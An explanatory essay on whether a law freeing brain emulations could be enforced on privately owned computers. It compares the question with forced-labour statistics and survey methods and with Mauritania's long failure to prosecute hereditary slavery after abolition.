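# Hidden forced labour after abolition, and whether emulated minds on private computers could be protected by law

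## What is a brain emulation, and what would a law freeing emulations have to enforce?

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. Philosophers, economists and futurists discuss emulations (some write "em" for short) because such a program could do a person's work, might have a person's feelings, and would run on a computer that belonged to somebody. A legislature could declare emulations free, but the declaration might not change much. No state today recognises property in human beings, yet the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. It would seem easier for an owner to hold a worker who is software, on a machine that no inspector sees, than one who must be kept in a house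 or on a fishing boat.

### From brain to program

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises its three steps: scan a brain, turn the scan into a working model, and find hardware that can run the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes present methods. Technicians fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. The process destroys the brain, so a human emulation made this way would have no living original to complain on its behalf.

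A wiring diagram shows how many connections run between two neurons but not how strong or fast they are, so it is not enough to build a model. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains the simplest workaround in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, and Shiu and colleagues tried it on the fruit fly in 2024. Input raises a neuron's voltage, which leaks away over time. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and sends input to its neighbours. Every neuron has the same settings. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is w × A_ij, where A_ij is the number of synapses in the map (negative if the connection is inhibitory) and w is a single constant that the modellers tune by trial and error. This crude model reproduced some simple behaviours, but a faithful emulation would need much more, including recordings from the living brain to set the missing values, rules for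 how connections change with experience, and a real or simulated body.

Developers train an AI system by adjusting a network until its outputs match a large body of examples, so the result isn't modelled on any particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches only the outputs, and reserve "emulation" for a model that produces its outputs through the same internal causes as the brain. They leave consciousness aside, but lawmakers who wanted to free emulations could not quite do that. They would have to believe that an emulation can suffer and refuse,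 or at least that the chance is high enough to act on.

The important legal fact about an emulation is that it is data. Its whole condition at any moment is a very long list of numbers, such as the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each synapse. Whoever holds the list can copy it, making two workers who share the same memories up to that moment and live separate lives after it. Stopping the program pauses the emulation, which would notice nothing until someone restarted it. Faster hardware speeds it up. At ten times human speed, it would live through ten years of work in one calendar year. Erasing every copy of the list ends the emulation. A slaveholder could kill a human slave but could not copy, pause or speed up that person.

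Emulating a human brain was still far off in late 2026. The largest brain map, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published that September, covers a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. It contains about 166,700 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion. In March, Eon Systems had shown a model of 139,255 fly neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form a memory. Hobbyists soon had the September map "playing" video games. Mineault looked at the code he could find, saw that most of these demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) says that emulating animals with fewer than a million neurons is possible within the decade, and that the main obstacle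 is a shortage of experimental data. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away".

### Slavery and forced labour in existing law

Two treaties define slavery and forced labour. The amended text of the United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955) keeps the 1926 definition of slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 covers work exacted from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person "has not offered himself voluntarily". None of its five exceptions would excuse the private owner of a server. They are compulsory military service, normal civic duties, minor community services, emergency work, and work after a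 court conviction, if a public authority controls that work and does not place the convict at the disposal of private parties.

Both definitions apply to persons, so a freedom law would first have to make an emulation a person, at least for this purpose. The 1926 wording would then fit fairly well. For decades governments and campaigners read it as banning only legal ownership. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a wider view in 2002, and in 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that "status" refers to slavery in law and "condition" to slavery in fact, which can persist after the law has changed. An emulation's host has an owner's powers in fact from the first day, because the host can use it, lend it, hand it over or destroy it regardless of the law. An honest host has the same powers, so the offence would have to be exercising them.

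Legal abolition, in the narrow sense, means that the state stops recognising property in persons. Courts no longer enforce a sale or send back a runaway, but holding a slave need not be a crime. Criminalisation goes further and makes it a punishable offence. *Antislavery in domestic legislation* (Schwarz and Allain, 2021) reviewed the laws of all 193 UN member states and found that many had stopped at abolition. It found no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade in 94 states, nearly half, and no penal provision against forced labour in 112. States that had ratified the relevant treaties were no more likely to have passed the criminal laws those treaties require.

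The count may overstate or understate legal protection. Schwarz and Allain recorded only whether a provision existed, and some provisions are narrow, covering the buying and selling of people but not other ways of holding them. Only 12 states used the language of the 1926 definition in their criminal law. But the count may also have missed statutes that are hard to find or translate, and 185 states punish human trafficking, so a prosecutor without a slavery offence can often charge trafficking instead. For an adult victim, however, the international definition of trafficking requires an act such as recruiting, moving or harbouring the person, and a means such as force or deception, as well as exploitation.

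Cardozo School of Law's *A Survey of Slavery & the Slave Trade* (2024) is a later check on fewer countries, compiling the laws of states that belong to the International Criminal Court. Of the 33 African members, 17 had some prohibition of slavery in their penal codes, and Tunisia had one in a separate act. That makes 18 of 33, which is close to the share Schwarz and Allain had found worldwide. Since they had found criminalisation most common in Africa, the survey gives little sign that the gap has closed.

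### What a freedom law would forbid

A statute that merely declared emulations free would be abolition in the narrow sense. It would void the owner's title and give the police no reason to call. A freedom law with any force would have to create crimes, and at least four of them:

- Owning an emulation, which takes in buying, selling, lending, pledging and bequeathing one. Where no sale has taken place, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody exercised an owner's powers in some other way.
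- Making an emulation work under threat of deletion or pain. The 1930 test carries over almost word for word, but the penalties include some that no human employer can impose, such as erasure, or long solitude without sight or sound. To prove the offence, an investigator has to know what passed between the owner and the emulation.
- Copying an emulation without its consent. Labour law has no counterpart to this. A copy remembers agreeing to whatever the original agreed to, and it is unclear whether that memory should bind it. If it does, one signature could commit thousands of workers, each of whom would begin life already under contract, much as a child in a slave caste begins life already a slave.
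- Denying exit. A human worker can sometimes walk out. An emulation leaves only if its host sends the file elsewhere and keeps no copy, and if some other machine will run it. In practice this is a duty on the host to cooperate, and somebody must also provide a place to go.

Someone who accepts the whole list may still be unsure whether it is slavery when a host deletes an emulation for refusing to work. One view is that it plainly is, because anyone who will be killed for refusing to work is a slave, whether human or software. The opposing view is that the host has only stopped running the emulation for free. Running it costs money for hardware, power and cooling, and a human who earns nothing may also go hungry without anyone having enslaved him. Those who call the deletion slavery reply that such hunger comes from nature, whereas deletion is a particular person's decision.

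Whether an unpaid hosting bill can make an emulation's work forced labour depends on who the host is. If emulations bought computing time in an open market, from hosts with no interest in their work, turning away a customer who could not pay would look like an eviction. If the host is also the employer, and nobody else will take the emulation in, the threat of losing its hosting over an unpaid bill becomes the menace of a penalty. This comes close to debt bondage, which a supplementary convention of 1956 lists among the practices similar to slavery.

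Pausing an emulation partly solves this problem. A host who stops the program and keeps the file, or passes it to a public archive, ends the free hosting without killing anyone. So the hosting argument may justify switching an emulation off, but not erasing it, unless storing the file is itself a serious expense. A legislature could write this distinction into the statute, but it would still have to decide how long a pause may last before it amounts to deletion, and whether an employer may threaten an emulation with a hundred-year pause to get a day's work from it.

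### The concealment argument

Suppose the legislature settles all of that. A worry remains that people will run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they want to them, undetectably. Money need not be the motive, since some people want power over others for its own sake. "Private" here means that the owner alone controls who may see what the computer runs. In steps, the argument is as follows:

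1. People evade bans on slavery where the work is hidden.
2. A private server hides work better than any human workplace does.
3. So a law freeing emulations would be far harder to enforce than the bans on human slavery.

The claim about evasion rests on history. Global Citizen (2026) quotes Tomoya Obokata, the United Nations special rapporteur on contemporary slavery, as saying that most countries have abolished slavery in law but forms of it persist. This is good evidence that bans fail, but it doesn't show how much of that failure is due to concealment. Answering that requires knowing why slavery in Mauritania outlasted its abolition in 1981, where forced labour is hidden in other countries, and how it is discovered. If neighbours know about a slave and the police decline to act, concealment is not the main problem and better inspection would not solve it.

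The claim about servers is technical and depends on two conditions. First, an emulation must lack the signs that reveal human forced labour, such as a worker who escapes or a neighbour who notices. Second, either the hardware must be small enough to escape notice, or an inspector who reaches the machine must be unable to tell what it is running.

Someone could accept both claims and still doubt the conclusion, which relies on a comparison with existing bans that are poorly enforced. It also matters how many owners would try to keep hidden emulations. If a hidden emulation earned its owner little more than a lawful one, or than an ordinary AI system doing the same job, a modest risk of punishment might deter most owners motivated by profit, though not those who want a victim. The remaining uncertainties are political: what policing private servers would require, who would pay for it, and whether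 governments would keep defending minds that have no power to overthrow them.

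## How many people are in forced labour today, and how is a hidden population counted?

Statisticians estimate that 27.6 million people are in forced labour, using household interviews, files on trafficking victims and a good deal of modelling.

### The estimate for 2021

An estimated 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, according to *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022). Another 22 million were in forced marriages, which brings the report's estimate for modern slavery to 49.6 million. The report is by two UN agencies, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), and Walk Free, a human rights group that campaigns against slavery. Walk Free's *Global findings* still gave the figure for 2021 in November 2026, so no newer global estimate seems to have appeared.

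Private actors outside the sex industry held about 17.4 million of the people in forced labour, or 63%. Another 6.3 million were in forced commercial sexual exploitation. States imposed forced labour on the remaining 3.9 million, more than half of them through prison labour that broke international rules. These state cases are poor evidence about concealment, because a government doesn't need to hide forced labour from its own authorities. Private actors imposed forced labour on about 23.7 million people across the first two groups, which is the better number for judging a ban that applies to private owners.

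| Region | People in forced labour (millions) | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 15.1 | 3.5 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Africa | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| The Americas | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Arab States | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| World | 27.6 | 3.5 |

More than half of the people in forced labour live in Asia and the Pacific, but the Arab States have the highest rate. Wealth doesn't protect a country much. Low-income countries have the highest rate of any income group, at 6.3 per thousand people, but high-income countries come second, at 4.4, even though they can best afford inspectors.

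### Asking households

The methodology volume of ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025) explains how the organisations reached these figures. From 2017 to 2020 the pollster Gallup surveyed 68 countries, usually with 1,000 to 1,200 interviews in each and 77,914 in all. (Separate surveys in 75 countries covered forced marriage, with 109,204 respondents according to Walk Free.) Interviewers went door to door in most years and telephoned in 2020. In each household they asked one randomly chosen person aged 15 or over whether that person, or anyone in the immediate family, had ever had to work against their will, for instance to repay a debt or for little or no pay. Those who said yes then described in their own words how the employer kept the worker from leaving.

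An answer counted as forced labour of an adult if it met five conditions:

- The worker was at least 18.
- The work was involuntary.
- Somebody used or threatened a penalty to impose it.
- The work was neither sexual nor military, since the organisations estimated those forms separately.
- The latest episode fell within the past five years.

Two coders independently checked the descriptions of coercion. They rejected cases where the worker mentioned only poverty, late pay or long hours, and accepted cases where the employer had used the threat of dismissal to abuse a vulnerable worker.

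The surveys asked about relatives for two reasons. Forced labour is rare enough that a thousand interviews yield few cases, and because the average family has about eight members, 77,914 interviews covered 628,598 people. Relatives can also report people whom an interviewer would never meet, such as a man confined to a fishing boat.

Unfortunately, people report far more forced labour for themselves than for their families. Respondents put their own rate over five years at 15.6 per thousand, against 8.0 for their spouses, 3.9 for their parents, 3.1 for their siblings and 1.6 for their children. Perhaps they don't know what happened to their relatives, or perhaps they exaggerate their own experience. The statisticians dealt with this by taking a weighted average, which in simplified form is

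estimate = α × (rate from self-reports) + (1 − α) × (rate from reports about relatives).

If self-reports are accurate, α should be 1. If self-reports overstate the truth by as much as reports about relatives understate it, α should be 0.5. The ILO, Walk Free and the IOM used the midpoint, 0.75.

A rough calculation with the raw counts shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of α. The reported rate for all relatives together is about 3.2 per thousand. The combined rate is 12.5 per thousand if α is 0.75, 9.4 if it is 0.5 and 15.6 if it is 1. The data give little guidance on which value to use, so this part of the estimate could be a quarter lower or higher than it is with α at 0.75.

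These rates cover anyone in forced labour at some time in five years, while the published total is for a single day. To get a single-day figure, the statisticians multiply by the average share of the period that those affected spent in forced labour. In their worked example, five people out of twelve experience forced labour at some time and spend an average of three-fifths of the period in it, so on average 5 × 0.6 = 3 people are in forced labour at any moment.

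Of the 189 countries and territories in the world estimate, 121 had no survey on forced labour. For these, the statisticians fitted a linear model to the surveyed countries and used it to predict each country's rate from other facts about it.

Household surveys also find too few cases of sexual exploitation, child labour and state-imposed labour. For the first two, the statisticians used case files from organisations that help trafficking victims. They modelled how common each form was relative to the forced labour of adults, then applied the result to the survey estimate. This method depends heavily on the files being representative of people who never received help. For state-imposed labour, they started with cases that the ILO's legal experts had criticised and searched UN, academic, charity and press reports for numbers.

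### How far to trust the total

Outside researchers have questioned such estimates since at least 2014, when Andrew Guth and colleagues examined Walk Free's country-by-country Global Slavery Index and questioned whether it could be replicated or relied on. The 2025 methodology volume partly addresses the replication problem by setting out the questions, the counting rule and the weights, but it appeared three years after the totals.

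Relying on people's memories is a serious problem for the surveys. They found 1,169 adults whose latest episode was less than six months old and 1,107 whose latest episode was six to twelve months old, but only 714 for the whole period from one to five years. ILO, Walk Free and IOM take this as a sign that people forget. Multiplying the past year's cases by five would give 11,380, nearly four times the 2,990 reported for the five years. But people also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, so some of the past year's cases may be older. The surveys also asked when the work had last happened, which puts anyone still in forced labour in the most recent group. The number of missing cases is therefore probably smaller than the multiplication suggests. Short episodes also add little to an estimate of how many people are in forced labour on a single day.

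The statisticians counted a refusal to answer the key questions as a case of forced labour, because they assumed the respondent feared reprisals. They didn't count "don't know" answers. Of the people asked about coercion, 6.1% refused to answer and 18.7% said they didn't know. Counting refusals may make the total too high, and leaving out the "don't know" answers may make it too low.

Other errors mostly make the total too low. The surveys left out institutions, places too dangerous for interviewers and some remote areas. The ILO, Walk Free and IOM think their figure of 3.3 million children may be only a small part of the true number.

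A sceptic can object that the definition is broad. Withheld pay was the most common form of coercion, affecting 36% of people in forced labour, and one in five faced a threat of dismissal. Many of these workers could leave, but they would lose their wages or their job. They are in forced labour under the 1930 convention, but their situation is not what most people imagine when they hear the word "slavery".

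These problems suggest that the total has the right order of magnitude but is not much more precise. The true figure could be 15 million or 50 million.

### Has forced labour grown since 2016?

The same organisations had estimated 24.9 million people in forced labour for 2016, so the estimated total rose by 2.7 million in five years. World population grew by about 6% in that period, which accounts for roughly 1.5 million of the increase. The rate rose only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people.

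Changes in method could easily explain a difference that small. *Global Estimates Methodology* (Joudo Larsen and David, 2017) describes an estimate built on 54 national surveys, while the later round used 68. The later round also followed new international guidelines for measuring forced labour, conducted some interviews by telephone, and used a different method of estimating figures for countries without surveys. The raw rate that respondents reported for themselves rose from 10.4 to 15.6 per thousand. Since the final rate barely changed while self-reports rose by half, it must depend heavily on the choice of countries, the weights and the assumed durations. These two rounds therefore can't show whether forced labour is becoming more common.

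Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable. ILO's *Measurement of forced labour* gives totals of 12.3 million for 2005 and 20.9 million for 2012. Those totals came from a different method, which starts from reported cases, so the apparent steady rise to 27.6 million may not be real.

### Estimating the unseen from overlapping lists

Biologists use that method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many have marks. When the method is used to count people, a name on a list serves as the mark. Statisticians call it multiple systems estimation when it uses several lists.

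Suppose that the police in a city have a list of 100 victims of forced labour, and a shelter has a list of 80. Twenty names are on both. A quarter of the shelter's victims are therefore known to the police. If the shelter's list is a fair sample of all victims, the police must know about a quarter of the whole population, which makes the total 400. In general,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both. Here the lists contain 160 different people (100 + 80 − 20), so an estimated 240 victims are on neither.

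The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, police often take the people they find to a shelter. Suppose the true total is 400 and the shelter finds 60 victims by itself, of whom 15 are also on the police list. The police then send it 20 more people from their list. The shelter's list has 80 names as before, but 35 of them are now on both lists, so the estimate falls to 100 × 80 / 35, or about 229, which is over 40% too low. If the shelter instead mostly helped migrants who avoid the police, and only 10 names were on both lists, the estimate would be 800, twice the true total.

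A third list helps, because statisticians can then measure how strongly pairs of lists attract or repel each other. Write n₁₁₀ for the number of people on the first two lists but not the third, and so on. The number on no list is then

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁).

This allows for referrals between any two organisations. It still assumes that the link between two lists is equally strong among people on the third list and people not on it. Researchers can't test that assumption, because they would need to know how many people are on none of the lists.

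In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman used multiple systems estimation to work out, for the British Home Office, how many victims of modern slavery there were in the United Kingdom. Police, local councils, charities and others had together listed 2,744 potential victims in 2013, and he estimated the true number at 10,000 to 13,000. Walk Free later used surveys and modelling for its index and estimated 122,000 for 2021, including people in forced marriages. The definitions and years differ, but a tenfold gap in a rich country with good records is a reason for caution about both methods.

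One cause of such gaps is that some victims may have no chance of being on any list. If the imaginary city had another thousand victims who never left the building where they worked and never met a police officer or shelter worker, the lists would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 400. An emulation on a private computer could be in the same position. Adding more lists would not reveal it, and a household survey would work only if a relative or acquaintance knew it existed.

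### Victims found and offenders convicted

The US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report adds up the cases that governments report. Its 2024 edition listed about 134,000 identified victims of trafficking worldwide in 2023, including some 42,000 victims of labour trafficking, and about 1,260 convictions for labour trafficking. In VOA's *2024 Trends in Trafficking*, a US ambassador called 2023 the third year in a row with notable progress on both labour-trafficking convictions and the identification of victims, but the totals are still far below the estimated number of people in forced labour.

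| Estimated number of people | For each identified victim of labour trafficking | For each labour-trafficking conviction |
|---|---|---|
| All forced labour, 27.6 million | about 660 | about 22,000 |
| Private forced labour outside the sex industry, 17.4 million | about 410 | about 14,000 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because it leaves out forced labour imposed by states and in the sex industry. But the estimates are for a single day, while the identified victims and convictions are totals for a year. More people pass through forced labour in a year than are in it on one day, so a strict comparison would widen the gap. On the other hand, one conviction may deal with an employer who held dozens of workers, and some governments report badly or not at all. Convictions have since risen, and the next edition recorded the most for labour trafficking to date, according to *The 2025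 Trafficking in Persons Report* by AIM, an anti-trafficking charity. A hundredfold rise would still leave 140 people per conviction in the second row.

Governments identify about one victim for every 410 people in private forced labour outside the sex industry, and they win one conviction for every 34 victims they identify. These ratios suggest that enforcement misses most cases at both steps, but far more at the first. Even if every identified victim led to a conviction, most offenders would still escape conviction. This is consistent with concealment being the main obstacle, but doesn't prove it, because authorities also miss victims when they don't look for them.

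Authorities seem to look for some kinds of victim more than others. In the global estimates, private forced labour outside the sex industry is nearly three times as common as forced commercial sexual exploitation. Yet 40% of the trafficking victims detected in 2024 were in sexual exploitation and 38% in forced labour, according to UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) figures reported in Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026). The imbalance is greater in the United States. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Human Trafficking Data Collection Activities, 2025* (2026) estimates that US police knew of 3,570 trafficking victimisations in 2022, 78% of which were sex trafficking. Legis1 reports that only 10 of the 146 trafficking cases federal prosecutors filed in fiscal 2024 were mainly about labour. Forced labour on a farm or building site is hardly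 better hidden than forced prostitution, so police priorities probably explain part of the difference. Another reason may be that the estimate for sexual exploitation is too low.

Detection can rise quickly when governments try harder. UNODC (2024) found that the number of detected victims of trafficking for forced labour rose by 47% between 2019 and 2022. Forced labour itself is unlikely to have grown that fast. The count also depends on whether police recognise victims as victims. Criminal groups hold many people in compounds and force them to defraud strangers online. According to Bastión's *Trata de personas*, UNODC's 2026 report warns that authorities largely treat these people as criminals. They are then counted as fraudsters rather than trafficking victims, even though the police have found them.

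### Comparison with slave societies

The total of 27.6 million is about 0.35% of the world's population. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, puts slaves at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, and at about 0.3% of the world today. On these figures, the share has fallen by a factor of nearly thirty, from 10% to 0.35%, so the large total does not prove that abolition achieved little.

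Hanson's figure of 10% for the American South is too low. The 1860 census recorded nearly 4 million slaves among about 12.2 million people in the slave states, about a third. His figure is closer to the share for the whole United States, which was nearly 13%. This correction makes the decline look larger, but Rome and the South are famous for slavery, so comparing them with the average for the whole modern world may exaggerate the decline. A fair comparison would use the world average before abolition, and nobody has good figures for that.

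The definitions don't match either, as Hanson warns. Historians of Roman or American slavery count people whom the law treated as property, usually for life. The modern total includes anyone whose employer is using a threat to make them work, even if the coercion lasts only a few months and the threat is the loss of back pay. Using the older definition for both periods would make today's share much smaller, while using the modern one would make the past share larger, because it would add serfs, bonded debtors and many convicts. Either change strengthens the case that coerced labour has become rarer.

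Hidden cases could in principle reverse this result, but only if the surveys missed almost everybody in forced labour. Ten per cent of today's population is about 790 million people. The highest rate in the surveys, which respondents reported for themselves, is 15.6 per thousand, or about 1.6%, and even that includes episodes of any length within a five-year period.

People do evade bans on slavery, but it doesn't follow that the bans are useless. Over 20 million people are in private forced labour despite abolition, but without it the share of humanity in forced labour might be far larger. How much larger is hard to estimate, because much else changed along with the law. Hanson lists moral censure and political coordination among the forces that now discourage slavery, but he also lists stronger states, fewer wars, better credit markets, greater wealth, automation and more complex jobs.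 Some of these would have reduced slavery even without a ban.

The regional rates don't show whether criminal laws against slavery reduce forced labour. Africa has the lowest rate, and Schwarz and Allain found such laws most common there, as one would expect if they worked. But Africa's rate is five-sixths of the world rate, and survey errors could account for a difference of that size. It would be better to look for the effect of a ban in a single country where the law changed and the old masters stayed where they were.

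## Why did slavery in Mauritania outlast its abolition?

Mauritania, a country of just under five million people on the western edge of the Sahara, abolished slavery in 1981, later than any other state. The families who had owned slaves kept their herds, their land and much of the political power. Slavery survived partly because it is hard to detect from the capital, but probably more because police, prosecutors and judges often did nothing about the cases they knew of.

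Nobody has a good count of the people still enslaved. The Associated Press (2026) cites an estimate from Walk Free's Global Slavery Index of 149,000 people in modern slavery, about 3% of the population. That total includes forced marriage and other kinds of forced labour, so the number in hereditary slavery must be lower. The *Slavery Report* from the advocacy group iAbolish says the US State Department put the number of slaves at 30,000 to 90,000 in 1993, when the population was two million, but in 2022 said only that slavery affected "a small but not insignificant portion" of Mauritanians. These figures are too rough to show whether slavery has declined.

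### A century of laws

France outlawed the slave trade in its West African colonies in 1905, while its army was still conquering Mauritania. The decree punished people for buying and selling slaves but did little for people already enslaved. The French governed the desert through local chiefs, many of them slaveholders, and did not want to upset them. After independence, the 1961 constitution promised every citizen equality before the law but, like the decree, set no penalty for keeping a slave.

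A military government announced abolition in 1980 and issued the ordinance in November 1981, so some accounts, such as Africanews' *Mauritania ratifies ILO convention to end modern day slavery* (2016), give the earlier year. The ordinance ended slavery as a legal status and promised compensation to slave owners, but it did not make slavery a crime, so prosecutors could not bring a slavery charge for another 26 years. A 2003 law punished trafficking, but trafficking usually involves recruiting or moving someone, and a hereditary slave is typically born in the household where they work.

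Parliament made slaveholding a crime only in 2007, punishable by five to ten years in prison. Officials who ignored a report of slavery could also be imprisoned. The law's worst gap was its complaint requirement. The encyclopedia article *Human trafficking in Mauritania* explains that a prosecution could start only if the slave filed a complaint, that charities could not file one on the slave's behalf, and that many slaves were illiterate and couldn't manage the paperwork.

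A 2015 law let established human rights organisations bring complaints, raised the maximum sentence to 20 years and led to three special courts, in Nouakchott, Nouadhibou and Néma. In 2020 parliament added a trafficking law that covers hereditary slavery and carries sentences of 10 to 20 years. Mauritania's legislation was now much stronger than that of the 94 states in which Schwarz and Allain found no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade.

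The three anti-slavery courts were weak. They shared a budget of about $48,650 for the year, according to the US State Department's *2023 Trafficking in Persons Report*. Two community leaders sat as jurors beside the judges in each court. These jurors were usually traditional leaders with no legal training, and people involved in the cases said they seriously hindered convictions. The courts had no prosecutors of their own, so they relied on ordinary prosecutors, who sometimes dropped slavery cases or filed them as other crimes. Most of the cases the anti-slavery courts did try were about slander.

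Politics may have further weakened the three anti-slavery courts. According to the US State Department's *2019 Trafficking in Persons Report*, the council in charge of judicial appointments abruptly moved or removed the experienced presiding judges of two of these courts in May 2018. The justice ministry had told all other courts to hand over their slavery cases, but judges transferred nine and kept an unknown number.

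In February 2025 the government replaced the three courts with a single tribunal for slavery, trafficking and migrant smuggling, which has its own prosecutor. The Government of Mauritania's *National report submitted pursuant to Human Rights Council resolutions 5/1 and 16/21* (2025) describes a procedure in which one judge hears offences that carry sentences of less than five years and three judges hear the rest. The judges normally sit in the district where the offence took place, which should help witnesses who can't afford to travel. This addresses several of the old complaints, but the judges must now divide their time between slavery cases and smuggling cases, which are probably easier to prove.

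### How masters keep hereditary slaves

The US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* describes the victims as members of the Haratine, a Black community largely descended from slaves of the Arab-Berber elite, and of the Halpulaar, Soninke and Wolof communities. The relationship between the slave's family and the master's is often generations old. Slaves work without pay, herding the master's animals or working in his house. Children start as young as five.

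Some masters keep a mother working without locking her in by keeping control of her children. If she leaves, she has to leave them behind.

A lack of identity papers is another obstacle. Families from slave communities have great difficulty getting birth certificates for their children, and a child without papers can't get schooling or public services. A government campaign in 2023 and 2024 registered 300,000 people in four months, but observers told the US State Department that people from these communities still had trouble. Someone who runs away without papers also cannot easily prove who they are.

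Former slaves also have no legal right to the land their families have farmed and lived on, so although they may be free to leave, they would have nowhere to farm. The US State Department reports that many survivors and their descendants are vulnerable to forced labour in fishing, mining, building, herding and domestic work. Some will escape one master and then work for another employer who doesn't pay them.

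Women who report their masters for rape also risk being prosecuted themselves, because sex outside marriage is a crime in Mauritania. Courts have convicted some women and girls of this crime after the men who held them raped them. The government reported no such prosecutions of victims in the year to March 2025, but earlier prosecutions had already discouraged women from testifying.

The master's hold depends on the slave having no good alternative, so it doesn't require much secrecy. Neighbours can see who herds the animals and who owns them, and in a small community they often know which family once belonged to which.

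Two of these methods would also work on emulated minds. An owner could threaten to delete one emulation unless another obeyed, and an emulation not on any official register would have as much trouble proving that it exists as a Haratine child without a birth certificate.

### What happened in the courts

The special court at Néma handed down the first convictions under the 2015 law in May 2016. It sentenced two men to five years each, the minimum, but suspended four of those years, leaving each man one year to serve. Later courts gave harsher sentences, including terms of 10 and 20 years imposed in Nouadhibou in March 2018.

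The US State Department's annual reports, which run from April to March, make it possible to follow the cases since then.

| Year to March | Prosecuted for hereditary slavery | Convicted | Convicted in absentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none reported | none reported | – |
| 2023 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 2024 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | none reported | none reported | – |
| 2026 | none reported | none reported | – |

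That makes 12 convictions in five years, seven of them in the defendant's absence. If Mauritania had only a thousand slaveholders, each would have faced about a 0.24% chance of conviction a year, and a much smaller chance of prison.

Even a long prison sentence may not be served. The US State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2024) gives the terms of the five people convicted in the year to March 2024 as two to 20 years, but only two of them were in prison. A third was due to begin her sentence a year later, and a fourth had been tried in absentia and was still at large. The fifth was sentenced to seven years but served none of it after settling with the victim out of court for about $5,110, although the 2015 law forbids such settlements.

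An appeal could also undo a conviction. In the year to March 2023, a court sentenced one man to ten years under the trafficking law for keeping another man in hereditary slavery. An appeals court then overturned the prison term in what seems to be the same case, and the justice ministry took the matter to the Supreme Court. But the appeals judges also ordered the re-arrest of a woman convicted in 2011 who had left prison early more than a decade earlier.

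In the year to March 2025, the courts stopped work for six months while the government set up the new tribunal, which could explain why nobody was prosecuted for hereditary slavery. The stoppage can't explain why the government again reported no prosecutions for it the following year. CRIDEM's *Mauritanie : 177 victimes de traite identifiées, mais l’assistance recule* gives the main figures from the State Department's 2026 report, published on 8 October. Prosecutions for trafficking of all kinds rose from 15 to 28 that year, and convictions from 8 to 22.

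Aqlame's *تقرير أمريكي* (2026), a Mauritanian news report on the same document, says that the new tribunal issued 151 rulings over the last two reporting periods. But the authorities prosecuted only 43 people for trafficking in that time, so most of the rulings must have dealt with something else, presumably migrant smuggling. The tribunal also ordered compensation in 17 cases related to trafficking. The government didn't tell the United States of any slaveholder convicted in the tribunal's early judgments.

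### What the search for victims found

The authorities found some slaves just as they stopped prosecuting masters. In the year to March 2025, a government committee identified at least 112 victims of trafficking, including 30 in hereditary slavery, the first such victims the government had identified in several years.

The other channels found nobody:

- The committee runs a hotline with a charity. It took more than 300 calls that year, but the government did not report identifying any victim through it. A year earlier, just over 100 calls had led to at least one victim.
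- The National Human Rights Commission has a separate hotline, and it reported no victims either.
- The commission also screens suspected slavery cases that charities bring to it. By early 2023 it had examined five in about four years and judged one to be slavery. It identified none in the next two years.
- Labour inspectors found no trafficking of any kind. They had little training and could not properly monitor informal work, which is where herders and house servants are.

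Some of the 300 hotline calls that produced no result may have had nothing to do with slavery, but a country with tens of thousands of people in some form of modern slavery should get a few genuine reports among that many calls. Either the victims and their neighbours don't use the hotline, or the people who answer it don't recognise what they hear. In earlier years, officials classed some cases with signs of forced labour as discrimination or ordinary exploitation.

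According to CRIDEM, the authorities identified 177 trafficking victims in the year to March 2026, of whom 47 were in sex trafficking and four in forced labour. The government did not specify the forms of trafficking for the remaining 126, but they could include hereditary slavery. Only 47 victims received help, down from 123 the year before.

### The government's account

The government submitted its own account to the United Nations before the January 2026 review of its human rights record. It credited its laws and a special monitoring unit with producing results, and reported that courts had sentenced 95 people to prison, given 21 suspended sentences, acquitted 39 people and dismissed the cases of two. It also listed 19 national awareness campaigns, 17 training workshops for judges, security forces and charities, a free telephone number and a fund for victims.

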